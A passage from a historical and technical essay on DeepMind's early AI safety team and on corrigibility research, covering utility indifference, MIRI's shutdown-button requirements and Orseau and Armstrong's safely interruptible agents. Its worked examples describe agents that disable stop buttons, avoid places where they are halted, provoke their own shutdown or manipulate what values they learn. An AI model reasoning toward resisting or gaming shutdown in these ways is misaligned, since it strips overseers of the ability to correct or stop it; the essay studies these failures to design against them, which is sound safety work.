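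The result about reward ranges has a direct counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, although it looks the most specific to AIXI. When an episode ends, the rewards stop, which has the same effect as a permanent reward of 0. If the cliff-walking exercise were changed so that every step still gave a reward of −1 but falling off ended the episode with no extra penalty, the best policy would be to jump off the cliff at the first opportunity.

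## Who joined DeepMind's safety team, 2010–2018

Some of the people who wrote about delusion boxes and self-modifying agents soon worked at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Shane Legg, one of the company's three founders, also came from universal artificial intelligence and had taken his doctorate under Marcus Hutter. A count of the safety team's early members suggests that the team came partly, rather than largely, from this field.

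### Shane Legg

Legg, who is from New Zealand, wrote his master's thesis at the University of Auckland in the mid-1990s about Solomonoff induction, on which Hutter later built AIXI. He then worked as a programmer, for a time at a start-up founded by Ben Goertzel. According to TIME, Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, unaware that a physicist had used it five years earlier, and popularised it with Goertzel.

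Shane Legg wrote his doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA in Switzerland and defended it at the University of Lugano (USI) on 17 June 2008. The university's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Hutter as research advisor and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA as co-advisor. Hutter had moved to ANU by then, but Legg's degrees are from Waikato, Auckland and Lugano. Describing the DeepMind researchers as an ANU group therefore leaves out the most influential of them.

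Most of Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about how well universal agents learn, how to define intelligence, and the limits computable agents face in approximating AIXI. Legg concedes in the abstract that no practical algorithm based on the theory has become widely used. He writes that the theory has so far been used mainly to study the mathematical properties of superintelligent machines.

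Legg also argues that the wider implications of truly intelligent machines deserve more study. If such machines would have a profound impact and have even a small probability of arriving in the foreseeable future, he thinks it is prudent to prepare in advance, because once they seem close it will be too late to think the issues through. He adds that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might both avert a disaster and bring great prosperity. The formal work on how a reward-maximising agent could go wrong came later, in papers such as Ring and Orseau's on the delusion box.

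The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. He went on to a fellowship in finance at Lugano and then to a neuroscience unit at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis in 2009. Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010.

In a 2011 interview for the forum LessWrong, when DeepMind was still young, Legg said that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* quotes the interview. He distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. He put the probability of the first at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate.

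The NZEdge article is a version of a profile from January 2017, when DeepMind had about 400 employees. Much of Legg's work then was hiring people and deciding where the company should focus next, and he also led its work on AI safety. Someone with a doctorate in universal artificial intelligence therefore had considerable influence over both recruitment and safety research. This is the best evidence that the field shaped the team, but it concerns hiring for the whole company. It doesn't show how Legg chose people for safety posts, or whether he cared which theory they had studied.

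### The first traces of a safety group

DeepMind has not given a founding date for its safety group. In November 2016, Business Insider reported that the company had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its "AI safety group", and that it was unclear when the group had formed. Krakovna had already used that name when she announced on Twitter that she had joined.

The group slightly predated the report. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Leike recalled that the technical safety team was "very small" when he applied and that DeepMind was just building it up. Some kind of team therefore existed in 2016, before the three hires arrived.

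It is harder to say whether the team existed in 2015 or earlier. Laurent Orseau was at DeepMind and publishing on the safe interruption of agents by June 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, held weekly meetings with DeepMind on technical AI safety, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Neither fact shows that DeepMind had a separate safety team, since a few researchers with a shared interest could publish and hold meetings without one. Legg could also have led "safety work" for years before it was anyone's job title.

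Two months after the press report, DeepMind's own review of the year, *DeepMind's work in 2016* (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017), covered research on Go, speech synthesis, memory and faster learning, along with projects in data-centre cooling and health care. It mentioned safety only as one of the subjects for the Partnership on AI, a new body that brought companies together with non-profits and academics, and did not mention the safety group or the people who had just joined it. It is therefore safe to say that a distinct group existed by November 2016, though it may have formed a year or more earlier.

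### The early members

Orseau was probably the first of the theorists to arrive after Legg. He was still an associate professor at AgroParisTech when Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him in September 2013 for *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He had trained in Rennes and finished his doctorate in 2007, the year he took that post. He was an established researcher who had written papers with Hutter but was never his student, and his work with Mark Ring had won prizes at the artificial general intelligence conferences of 2011 and 2012. He moved to DeepMind sometime between that interview and the middle of 2016.

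Leike took the most direct academic route. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, where he worked on software verification, and then wrote his doctorate at ANU under Hutter. He went to FHI as a postdoctoral researcher because he expected to continue doing theory, but he decided that experiments were more valuable and moved to DeepMind in 2016 after about six months.

Krakovna came to AI safety through the rationality community rather than through AIXI. According to Business Insider, she had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google. In her own account, the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she describes getting involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and, often, in the future of AI, as a graduate student. She became convinced that AI safety was important and co-founded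 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's survival. Organising its events introduced her to AI researchers and pushed her thesis towards machine learning, and she ended up studying how to interpret what learning systems do.

Ortega, the third hire in the press report, had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to sequential decision-making. He is the hardest of the group to classify, because Hutter's theory also concerns sequential decisions and draws on information theory. He fits better under other work on RL and decision theory because he had trained elsewhere and used different tools.

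Tom Everitt, one of Hutter's doctoral students at ANU, had written the papers on self-modification and on avoiding wireheading. He published with DeepMind's researchers in 2017, while still a student, and joined the company after completing his thesis in 2018.

Two others, Miljan Martic and Andrew Lefrancq, were engineers. Martic worked with Leike, Legg and researchers at OpenAI on a 2017 paper about learning rewards from human judgements. Lefrancq had already helped build DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional training environment that the company released in December 2016 and that was not specifically related to safety. Neither has a record of publishing on universal artificial intelligence. Leike told Wiblin that research engineers at DeepMind specialise in implementing models and making them work, which leaves the scientists more time for conceptual questions.

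Ramana Kumar came from formal verification, the use of logic to prove that software does what it should. His Cambridge doctorate was about a compiler and a theorem prover that could be verified this way. In 2015 he and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published a paper on how a proof system can reason about itself, a problem close to Fallenstein and Soares's question of how an agent could trust its own successors. Kumar's name is not on the team's 2017 papers but appears on its work by 2019, so his starting date is less certain than the other members' dates.

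| Person | Training | At DeepMind by | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctorate under Hutter, Lugano | 2010, as co-founder | Hutter's student |
| Laurent Orseau | Doctorate in France | June 2016 | Universal-AI collaborator |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate under Hutter, ANU | November 2016 | Hutter's student |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate in statistics, Harvard | November 2016 | Other field |
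| Pedro Ortega | Doctorate in machine learning, Cambridge | November 2016 | Other RL or decision theory |
| Andrew Lefrancq | Engineer | December 2016 | Other field |
| Miljan Martic | Engineer | June 2017 | Other field |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate under Hutter, ANU | 2018, co-author from 2017 | Hutter's student |
| Ramana Kumar | Doctorate in formal verification, Cambridge | 2019 at the latest | Other field |

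### Oxford, Berkeley and London

Most of the theorists knew one another before they were colleagues. In 2016 Leike, Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter published a proof that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments. The paper won the best student paper award at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Leike was either finishing at ANU or new to FHI when he worked on it, and Orseau was already at DeepMind. At the same conference, Leike presented a solution to the grain-of-truth problem that he had developed with two MIRI researchers, and Orseau presented a paper on safe interruption that he had written with Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

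FHI was an obvious place from which to move to DeepMind, since the two organisations held monthly seminars, alternating between Oxford and London, as well as the weekly meetings. At one seminar, Orseau outlined his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley on how a machine might learn what a person wants. Leike remained a research associate at FHI after he joined DeepMind.

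MIRI belonged to the same network. Ten of its members flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week-long workshop on the control of AI with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). MIRI and FHI then held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions, with about fifteen on a typical day. FHI had about 24 people, including associates and support staff, and most of them worked on other subjects. By FHI's figures, a single event could therefore bring together a large share of the people working on the technical side of AI control.

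Internships were another way into the team. Evans ran a programme at FHI for interns in AI safety and machine learning, and in 2016 the institute hosted Daniel Filan, who had written the self-modification paper with Everitt and Hutter. FHI collaborated with several groups, and not all of its interns went on to DeepMind. Filan went on to doctoral research at Berkeley.

Krakovna had a different kind of connection. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind. There is no public account of him having any part in her hiring. But this link is at least as close as some of the academic ones, so a shared acquaintance alone can't show that universal artificial intelligence was the reason someone was hired.

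### What the count gives

"Largely" is accurate only if it describes at least a clear majority. The two simplest samples to check are the hires in the November 2016 press report and the names on a 2017 paper by the team. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which set out a series of small test environments, has eight authors: Leike, Martic, Krakovna, Ortega, Everitt, Lefrancq, Orseau and Legg.

The result depends on who counts as a member and what counts as the background. The "universal-AI circle" in the table below includes Hutter's students and his collaborators in the field. The last column includes only the doctoral students he supervised at ANU.

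| Sample | People | Universal-AI circle | Hutter's ANU doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires reported in November 2016 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The same hires and Orseau | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All gridworlds authors | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Gridworlds authors without Legg | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Gridworlds authors without Legg and the two engineers | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gridworlds authors without Legg, with Kumar added | 8 | 3 | 2 |

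Only one of these samples has a majority from the universal-AI circle, by three to two. It leaves out the engineers, which is reasonable if the question is who set the research questions, but it counts Everitt, who was still a student in Australia. Without him, the scientists split evenly. Counting Legg is also questionable, because he was a founder and nobody recruited him to the team. Including Ortega would give the circle five of the eight gridworlds authors, but the definition of the circle would then cover a good deal of ordinary research on learning and decisions.

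People from universal artificial intelligence made up about half of the early team and a larger share of its theorists. "Largely from universal artificial intelligence" is therefore defensible only for the research scientists. "Largely from ANU" is not accurate for any sample, because Hutter's ANU students were never more than half of one, and they were only a quarter of the people who wrote the paper.

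Author lists are an imperfect guide to who was on the team. They include people who helped with one project but worked elsewhere in the company, and they omit team members who didn't contribute to that paper. The 2017 paper on human judgements had six authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Orseau also published on search algorithms, so his name on a safety paper doesn't mean that he worked only on safety. With samples this small, misclassifying one person can change a share by more than ten percentage points.

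Even so, half is a large share for such a small field. Very few people had a doctorate in universal artificial intelligence or had published on it, while thousands worked on machine learning.

### Possible reasons

DeepMind has not published the criteria it used to choose its first safety researchers. No advert for those posts has come to light, nor has any account by Legg of what he was looking for. Explanations of the choices therefore rest on circumstantial evidence and on what a few of the people hired said afterwards.

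Legg's network is the most obvious possible explanation for who joined, and it very likely played some part. He had written with Hutter and with Joel Veness, another of Hutter's collaborators. Legg spent much of his time on hiring, and he met Leike before Leike joined, because all three founders interviewed him. Other people from IDSIA had joined DeepMind in its first years, including Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, who had been doctoral students of Legg's co-advisor, Schmidhuber.

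But there is no direct evidence of it in the cases that matter. Leike called his own application atypical, which he attributed to the team's small size, and didn't mention a recommendation from Hutter. Hutter was also outside the company at the time. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* gives 2019 as the year he moved to DeepMind. He could still have written references for his students, as supervisors do.

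A shortage of candidates may explain more. Suppose that DeepMind wanted people who could do research on learning agents and who also cared about the long-term safety of AI. Very few people fitted that description in 2016, and universal artificial intelligence was one of the few academic fields in which anyone had published on how a very capable reward-maximiser might behave. If people from the field were 1% of the suitable candidates, and DeepMind chose five scientists at random, the chance that three or more came from the field would be about one in 100,000. If they were 40% of the candidates, it would be almost one in three. Both percentages are hypothetical, and nobody hires at random. The calculation shows only that DeepMind need not have favoured the field if the pool of candidates was small enough.

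Leike's remarks to Wiblin and Harris point in this direction. The interview appeared in March 2018, but he spoke of a June 2017 paper as just released, so he was probably describing the team about a year after he joined. He said the team wanted to hire more people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience, but that too few of them were excited about safety. He thought anyone who could already do machine learning research had all the skills needed for safety research. He said applicants usually took a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. He did not list AIXI or any other theory of ideal agents among the things a candidate should know.

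This career advice is the closest thing to a statement of hiring criteria from the early years, and it counts against the idea that the team was looking for universal-AI theorists in particular. But Leike was giving it to strangers, after he had turned from theory to experiments. Legg may have had other criteria a year earlier, when he was choosing the first few people.

DeepMind's existing commitment to RL may have narrowed the pool further. The founders' review of 2016 describes many agents that learn by reward, from the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go to a method that made learning on some tasks about ten times faster. Hutter's students worked on rewards, policies and values, so they shared a technical vocabulary with the rest of the company. MIRI's researchers were thinking about similar dangers, but much of their work used mathematical logic. Leike told Wiblin that the right preparation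 for MIRI's agenda would probably be a doctorate in logic, and contrasted this with machine-learning doctorates, which he thought were in shorter supply.

DeepMind's commitment to RL explains why a universal-AI theorist would fit in better than a logician, but not why its safety researchers came from Hutter's circle rather than the much larger RL groups at other universities. To explain that, one would have to add that few people in those groups were interested in AGI safety. Krakovna and Kumar also don't fit the explanation, since neither had trained in RL.

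The last explanation is that an existing interest in AGI may have led people to universal artificial intelligence, rather than the reverse. Leike is the clearest case. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he dates his interest in AGI and its safety to around 2012, when he was a master's student working on software verification and reading about the subject online. He came across AIXI only after that. Deep learning had not yet taken off and nobody knew how AGI might be built, but AIXI was a model of AGI that one could prove things about. He went to Hutter to understand AGI theoretically.

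If that is right, the doctorate gave Leike methods and colleagues but not his concern about safety. He would have been a plausible candidate for the team even if he had written his thesis on something else, as Krakovna did. By her own account, she too first became convinced that safety mattered, then helped to found an institute, moved her thesis towards machine learning and finally joined DeepMind. Legg, too, had worked on Solomonoff induction and was using the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before he earned a doctorate in Hutter's field.

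Leike and Krakovna were both looking back on their careers, and people tend to make their past choices sound more deliberate than they were. Two or three cases are also too few to establish a rule. But self-selection and the shortage of candidates are complementary explanations. If people who worried about AGI around 2012 were drawn to the one mathematical theory of it, that theory would supply a good share of the qualified candidates in 2016, whoever did the hiring.

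### Hutter's students in other jobs

The explanations differ in what they imply about people from the same circle who did not join the safety team. If training in universal artificial intelligence were enough to lead someone to safety work, most of Hutter's students and colleagues at DeepMind should have done it. If Legg's network were important, people from the circle should have worked throughout the company. If prior interest in safety determined who joined, some should have gone into the field without joining DeepMind.

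At least four people from the circle joined DeepMind by 2018 but worked mainly on subjects other than safety. Veness, who had developed MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI that learned Pacman, co-wrote DeepMind's 2015 paper on a neural network that learned Atari games from the screen. Lattimore, who had written his doctorate under Hutter at ANU, was at the University of Alberta in 2016 and then moved to DeepMind, where he became known for his work on the theory of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Peter Sunehag, a former postdoctoral researcher in Hutter's group, studied teams of learning agents.

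John Aslanides studied the same theory at the same university as Leike, one of the safety team's first members, but his early work at DeepMind was on general RL, including a set of tests for comparing learning algorithms. Aslanides writes on his website that Leike and Hutter jointly supervised his master's thesis at ANU, which he finished in 2016, and that he has been at DeepMind since 2017. The thesis led to *AIXIjs*, the software demonstration of universal agents.

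Of the eight people from Hutter's circle discussed here, four (Legg, Orseau, Leike and Everitt) worked on safety. That is far above the share for DeepMind as a whole, which had about 400 employees and only a handful of safety researchers. The circle's true share could be lower, because the other four are well-known examples and not a complete list. The training, or whatever led people to seek it, does seem to go with an interest in safety. But it clearly didn't determine what anyone worked on, and members of the circle also worked in other parts of the company, which suggests that DeepMind valued them as RL researchers in general.

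Filan and Michael Cohen instead pursued safety research outside DeepMind. Filan joined Russell's group at Berkeley, which works on how machines can learn human preferences. Cohen studied at ANU and, with Hutter and Elliot Catt, wrote the papers on strongly asymptotically optimal agents and on the dangers of an agent that never stops exploring. He then went to Oxford for his doctorate and continued to work on how very capable agents might go wrong. Because both worked elsewhere, their focus on safety is hard to attribute to Legg's hiring and easier to explain by their own interest.

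## Safely interruptible agents, 2016

In June 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on how to stop a machine that is still learning. Someone supervising a robot may sometimes have to halt it to protect it or its surroundings. If the robot learns from rewards and each halt reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid places where people halt it, or to disable the button that stops it. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that teach an agent neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. They called this property safe interruptibility.

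The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although its designers consider fetching more important. (This counts the reward per job. In the paper's diagram, walking outside is a separate step with no reward, which would make sorting the better choice even in dry weather.) The designers chose the right rewards, but the person's interventions changed the task the robot was learning.

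### Indifference and corrigibility

Armstrong had been working on a related problem for years. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A clever AI would neutralize the detonator before turning against them. Armstrong proposed changing the utility function so that the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up.

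Suppose a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off. Take all the possible worlds with the same history up to that event, and call those with an explosion $E_1$ and those without one $E_0$. If $u$ is the original utility function and $U$ gives the average utility of a set of worlds, the new function $v$ leaves every world in $E_0$ alone and corrects every world $\omega$ in $E_1$:

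$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

If the worlds without an explosion are worth 10 on average and those with one are worth 2, the correction adds 8 to each world with an explosion. Both sets then average 10, so the AI gains nothing by seizing the detonator. The designers need access to the utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied the same correction to changes of goal. An agent that learns its values from people may try to influence what it learns. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes or causing deaths is right, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks which is right, it expects to be told that baking cakes is, so asking is worth 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong's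 remedy compensates the agent for the utility it expects to lose when its goal changes and subtracts the utility it expects to gain under the new goal. The agent then pursues its old goal until the change and its new goal afterwards, without trying to cause or prevent the change.

Some people had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. Armstrong preferred to adjust the AI's values, because giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

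He was also one of the four authors of a paper that gave the wider problem its name. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. It must not deceive or manipulate them, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the first release of this work in October 2014, three months before the workshop where it appeared. For the special case of a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the agent's utility function:

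1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause the press.
4. It gives an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

Nayebi (2026) still uses these five requirements as the definition of corrigibility.

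The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to normal work and 4 to shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 7. If blocking the button reduces utility by 1, blocking it has a utility of 9, so the agent blocks it. If the programmers raise the utility of shutting down to 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and making sure that someone presses it is worth 20. An agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers shut it down.

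Indifference removes both incentives. Writing $U_N$ for the normal utility and $U_S$ for the utility of shutting down, Soares and colleagues add to the shutdown case a correction that depends on the agent's first action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbf{E}[\,U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\,a\,] - \mathbf{E}[\,U_S \mid \text{pressed};\,a\,]$$

In the example, $f$ is 10 − 4 = 6. Shutting down now counts as 10, so blocking the button would only lose the agent 1.

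But the agent now behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, and this causes two new problems. First, if it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey shutdown commands would reduce its utility by 0.1, it will build machines that ignore those commands. It will do this however dangerous unstoppable machines would be, because the correction fully compensates it for a bad shutdown. Second, it will not give up any utility, however little, to preserve its own shutdown behaviour.

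The other problem is that the agent can "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The value of the unpressed case rises to 10, and the correction raises the pressed case to 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this. They were less hopeful about the first problem, since the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

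### Interruption as a policy

Utility indifference concerns programmers' changes to an agent's goals. Orseau and Armstrong kept the aim of indifference but applied it, as safe interruptibility, to programmers' interventions in the agent's everyday behaviour, a difference MIRI explained when it announced their paper.

In the warehouse example, the shutdown is an event in the robot's environment, like the rain, so the robot learns about it as it learns about everything else. Orseau and Armstrong instead have the interruption temporarily override the robot's choice of action. The learning algorithm then treats this as if the robot had switched to another policy on its own.

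An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function $I$ looks at the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, for instance 1 when an operator has sent a stop signal or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ specifies what the robot then does, such as backing away or standing still. The third part is a sequence of numbers $\theta_t$ that limits how reliably the robot responds at time $t$. Together they turn any policy $\pi$ into an interruptible one:

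$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a\mid h) = \theta_t\, I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t\, I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the history and $a$ is an action. Suppose an operator has pressed the button, so $I(h)=1$, and $\theta_t$ is 0.9. The interruption policy always stops, while the robot's own policy would stop with probability 0.2. The robot then stops with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. $I$ and $\theta_t$ describe how the robot responds after a press, not how likely somebody is to press the button, so Orseau and Armstrong count them as part of the agent rather than its environment.

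The probability $\theta_t$ that the button works has to stay below 1 so that the agent can explore. If an interruption always took over in some state, the agent could never try its other actions there and might never learn which is best. But $\theta_t$ must also tend to 1, because operators want a button that works.

How fast the interruption probability $\theta$ may rise depends on how fast the agent's exploration declines. Suppose an agent with $m$ actions picks one at random with probability $\varepsilon$. On its $n$-th visit to a state, it tries any given action without interruption with probability at least $\varepsilon(1-\theta)/m$. Orseau and Armstrong let both $\varepsilon$ and $1-\theta$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this probability shrinks like $1/n$. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If both shrank like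 $1/n$, the probability would shrink like $1/n^2$, which has a finite sum, and the guarantee would fail.

With the simplest constants, $\theta$ is 0.9 after a hundred visits to a state and 0.99 after ten thousand. This schedule would make a poor emergency stop for a new robot, but it allows for the worst case, in which somebody tries to interrupt the agent at every step. If the operator rarely uses the button, the agent has plenty of time to explore, so a faster schedule might work in practice. Orseau and Armstrong left open how much faster $\theta$ could rise without losing the guarantees.

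The difficulty arises only while the agent is learning. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, designers can add interruptions without affecting what the agent has learned. The difficulty remains for an agent that keeps adapting to a changing world.

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by what the agent would do if the interruptions stopped. They consider an agent that learns while people interrupt it, and at each moment they compare the policy it would follow without interruptions to the best possible policy from that point on. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence $\theta_t$ that tends to 1 makes the difference in value vanish over time. Such an agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. As with asymptotic optimality, a weak version requires only the average difference to vanish.

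### Two states and three algorithms

A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. The agent starts in state $s_1$ with a discount of 0.5. Action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in $s_1$. Action $a$ earns 1 and takes it to state $s_2$, where $a$ earns 1 again. But in $s_2$ an interruption can force the agent to take $b$, which earns 0 there.

Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is best, because it earns 1 at every step and is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If interruptions succeed in $s_2$ at least half the time, the same behaviour is worth at most

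$$1 + 0.5 \times (0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

The last term generously credits the agent with the full reward at every step after its first visit to $s_2$. Always taking $b$ is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task therefore learns to stay in $s_1$, where nobody can interrupt it, without damaging any button. It falls short of the best uninterrupted policy by 0.2 at every step, so it isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

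Whether an agent learns this depends on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. The table gives the values each method converges to in $s_1$ if interruptions succeed half the time and the agent's random exploration falls to zero. Without interruptions, $s_2$ is worth 2 if the agent takes $a$ there and 1 if it takes $b$.

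| Method | Action it assumes in $s_2$ | Value of $a$ in $s_1$ | Value of $b$ in $s_1$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, $a$ | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | $a$ |
| Sarsa | The one executed, $a$ or $b$ | At most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 | 1.8 | $b$ |
| Safe-Sarsa | One drawn from its own policy, $a$ | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | $a$ |

When an interruption forces $b$ in $s_2$, Q-learning lowers its estimate for $b$ there and leaves its estimate for $a$ unchanged. Its value for going to $s_2$ also stays the same, because that value depends only on the best action there. The interruptions affect which estimates Q-learning updates most often, but not the values they converge to. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, provided that the environment is a finite Markov decision process in which the agent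 can get from any state to any other, that rewards are bounded, and that exploration and learning rates shrink suitably.

Sarsa's values converge to those of the interrupted task, and the example shows that this can lead it to the wrong policy.

Safe-Sarsa repairs Sarsa by changing one symbol in its update. It draws the next action from the agent's own policy, $a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s')$, even if an interruption then makes the agent do something else. Its values no longer depend on $\theta$, and it is safely interruptible in the strong sense under the same conditions as Q-learning.

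These results depend on the interruption replacing the robot's action. In the original warehouse example, the robot chooses to carry a box and a person then picks the robot up. Q-learning would record that carrying a box in the rain earned nothing, and it would learn to stay indoors, just as Sarsa would. The theorem applies only if the operator makes the robot drive itself back inside, so that the learning algorithm records driving inside as the action taken. It does not cover pulling the plug or moving the robot by hand, because a person who does either is still part of the robot's environment.

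### A universal agent that can be interrupted

Q-learning and Sarsa work in a small class of environments, but people who worried that a very intelligent machine would resist being switched off had much more capable agents in mind. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a counterexample, an agent that learns to act well in every environment of a huge class without learning to resist interruption.

AIXI, the obvious candidate, does not meet this definition of safe interruptibility. The definition requires an agent to approach the best policy, and AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal when no one interrupts it. This doesn't show that AIXI would resist an operator.

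Orseau and Armstrong therefore used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had described in 2011. This agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments. It finds the first one on the list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. Occasionally, it acts at random for about $\log t$ steps, where $t$ is the current time.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" makes two small changes to the original agent. The original begins a random stretch with probability $1/t$, which would have forced $\theta_t$ to rise as slowly as $1 - 1/\log(\log t)$, reaching only 0.62 after a million steps. The modified agent explores more often, with probability roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$, which allows $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, or about 0.93 after a million steps. It also does not switch policies between random stretches, which made one of the proofs simpler.

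The proof has to show that interruptions don't leave the agent stuck with a wrong model. As evidence accumulates, the agent only moves down its list, and it can't move past the true environment because nothing it sees will contradict that one. So it eventually settles on some model. Suppose that model is wrong, and bad enough that the agent loses a noticeable amount of value a fixed share of the time. Then at each of those times, some sequence of actions of fixed length $\tau$ would expose the error.

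The agent could perform this sequence during a random stretch. With two actions and $\tau = 5$, the odds of choosing the right sequence are 1 in 32. The agent also has to begin a random stretch at the right time, with a probability of about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and complete five steps without an interruption, with a probability of at least about $(1/\log t)^5$. The product of these probabilities is tiny, but it shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all times is infinite. The agent will therefore eventually perform the test and discard the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on that model. Random stretches also take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so the average loss they cause shrinks too.

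By the theorem, this agent is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. "Weakly" means that the agent can keep acting badly forever, as long as its bad actions become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no agent can meet the strong standard in all these environments, so a better proof could not remove this limitation.

Assuming a deterministic world is a larger concession. In such a world, one wrong prediction eliminates a model. If rain is truly random, no single wet or dry day refutes a forecast of 50%, so the argument doesn't carry over as it stands. The Q-learning theorem allows for chance, but only in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can revisit. Neither theorem covers a large, random world in which some mistakes are permanent.

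The result is a sound but narrow counterexample to the claim that great learning ability by itself makes an agent resist interruption. The agent is indifferent to interruption because Orseau and Armstrong designed it to always follow the policy that would be best if its chosen actions went ahead, so it doesn't plan for interruptions. An agent that predicted interruptions and planned for the reward it would actually get could behave quite differently.

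### What came from universal artificial intelligence

Only some of this work needed the theory in which Orseau had made his name.

| Part of the paper | Main tools |
|---|---|
| Interruption as an imposed policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning, where similar temporary policies are known as options |
| The definition of safe interruptibility | Universal AI: asymptotic optimality, and histories in place of states |
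| Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe-Sarsa | Ordinary convergence proofs for Markov decision processes |
| The universal-agent theorem | Universal AI throughout |

The best-known result, that interruptions do not change what Q-learning eventually learns, concerns ordinary reinforcement learning. In a finite Markov decision process, the definition only needs to require that the agent's values converge to the correct ones despite the interruptions. The more general definition is needed only where an agent can make irreversible mistakes, because "learns the best policy" then has no obvious meaning.

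The theory's influence on the central idea is harder to measure. Orseau's papers with Mark Ring had tried to remove AIXI's separation from its world, but the 2016 paper uses a similar separation. It treats the interruption as part of the agent, outside the environment the agent learns about, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid it. A robot that could learn how its own override worked would no longer fit the model.

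### The red button and its critics

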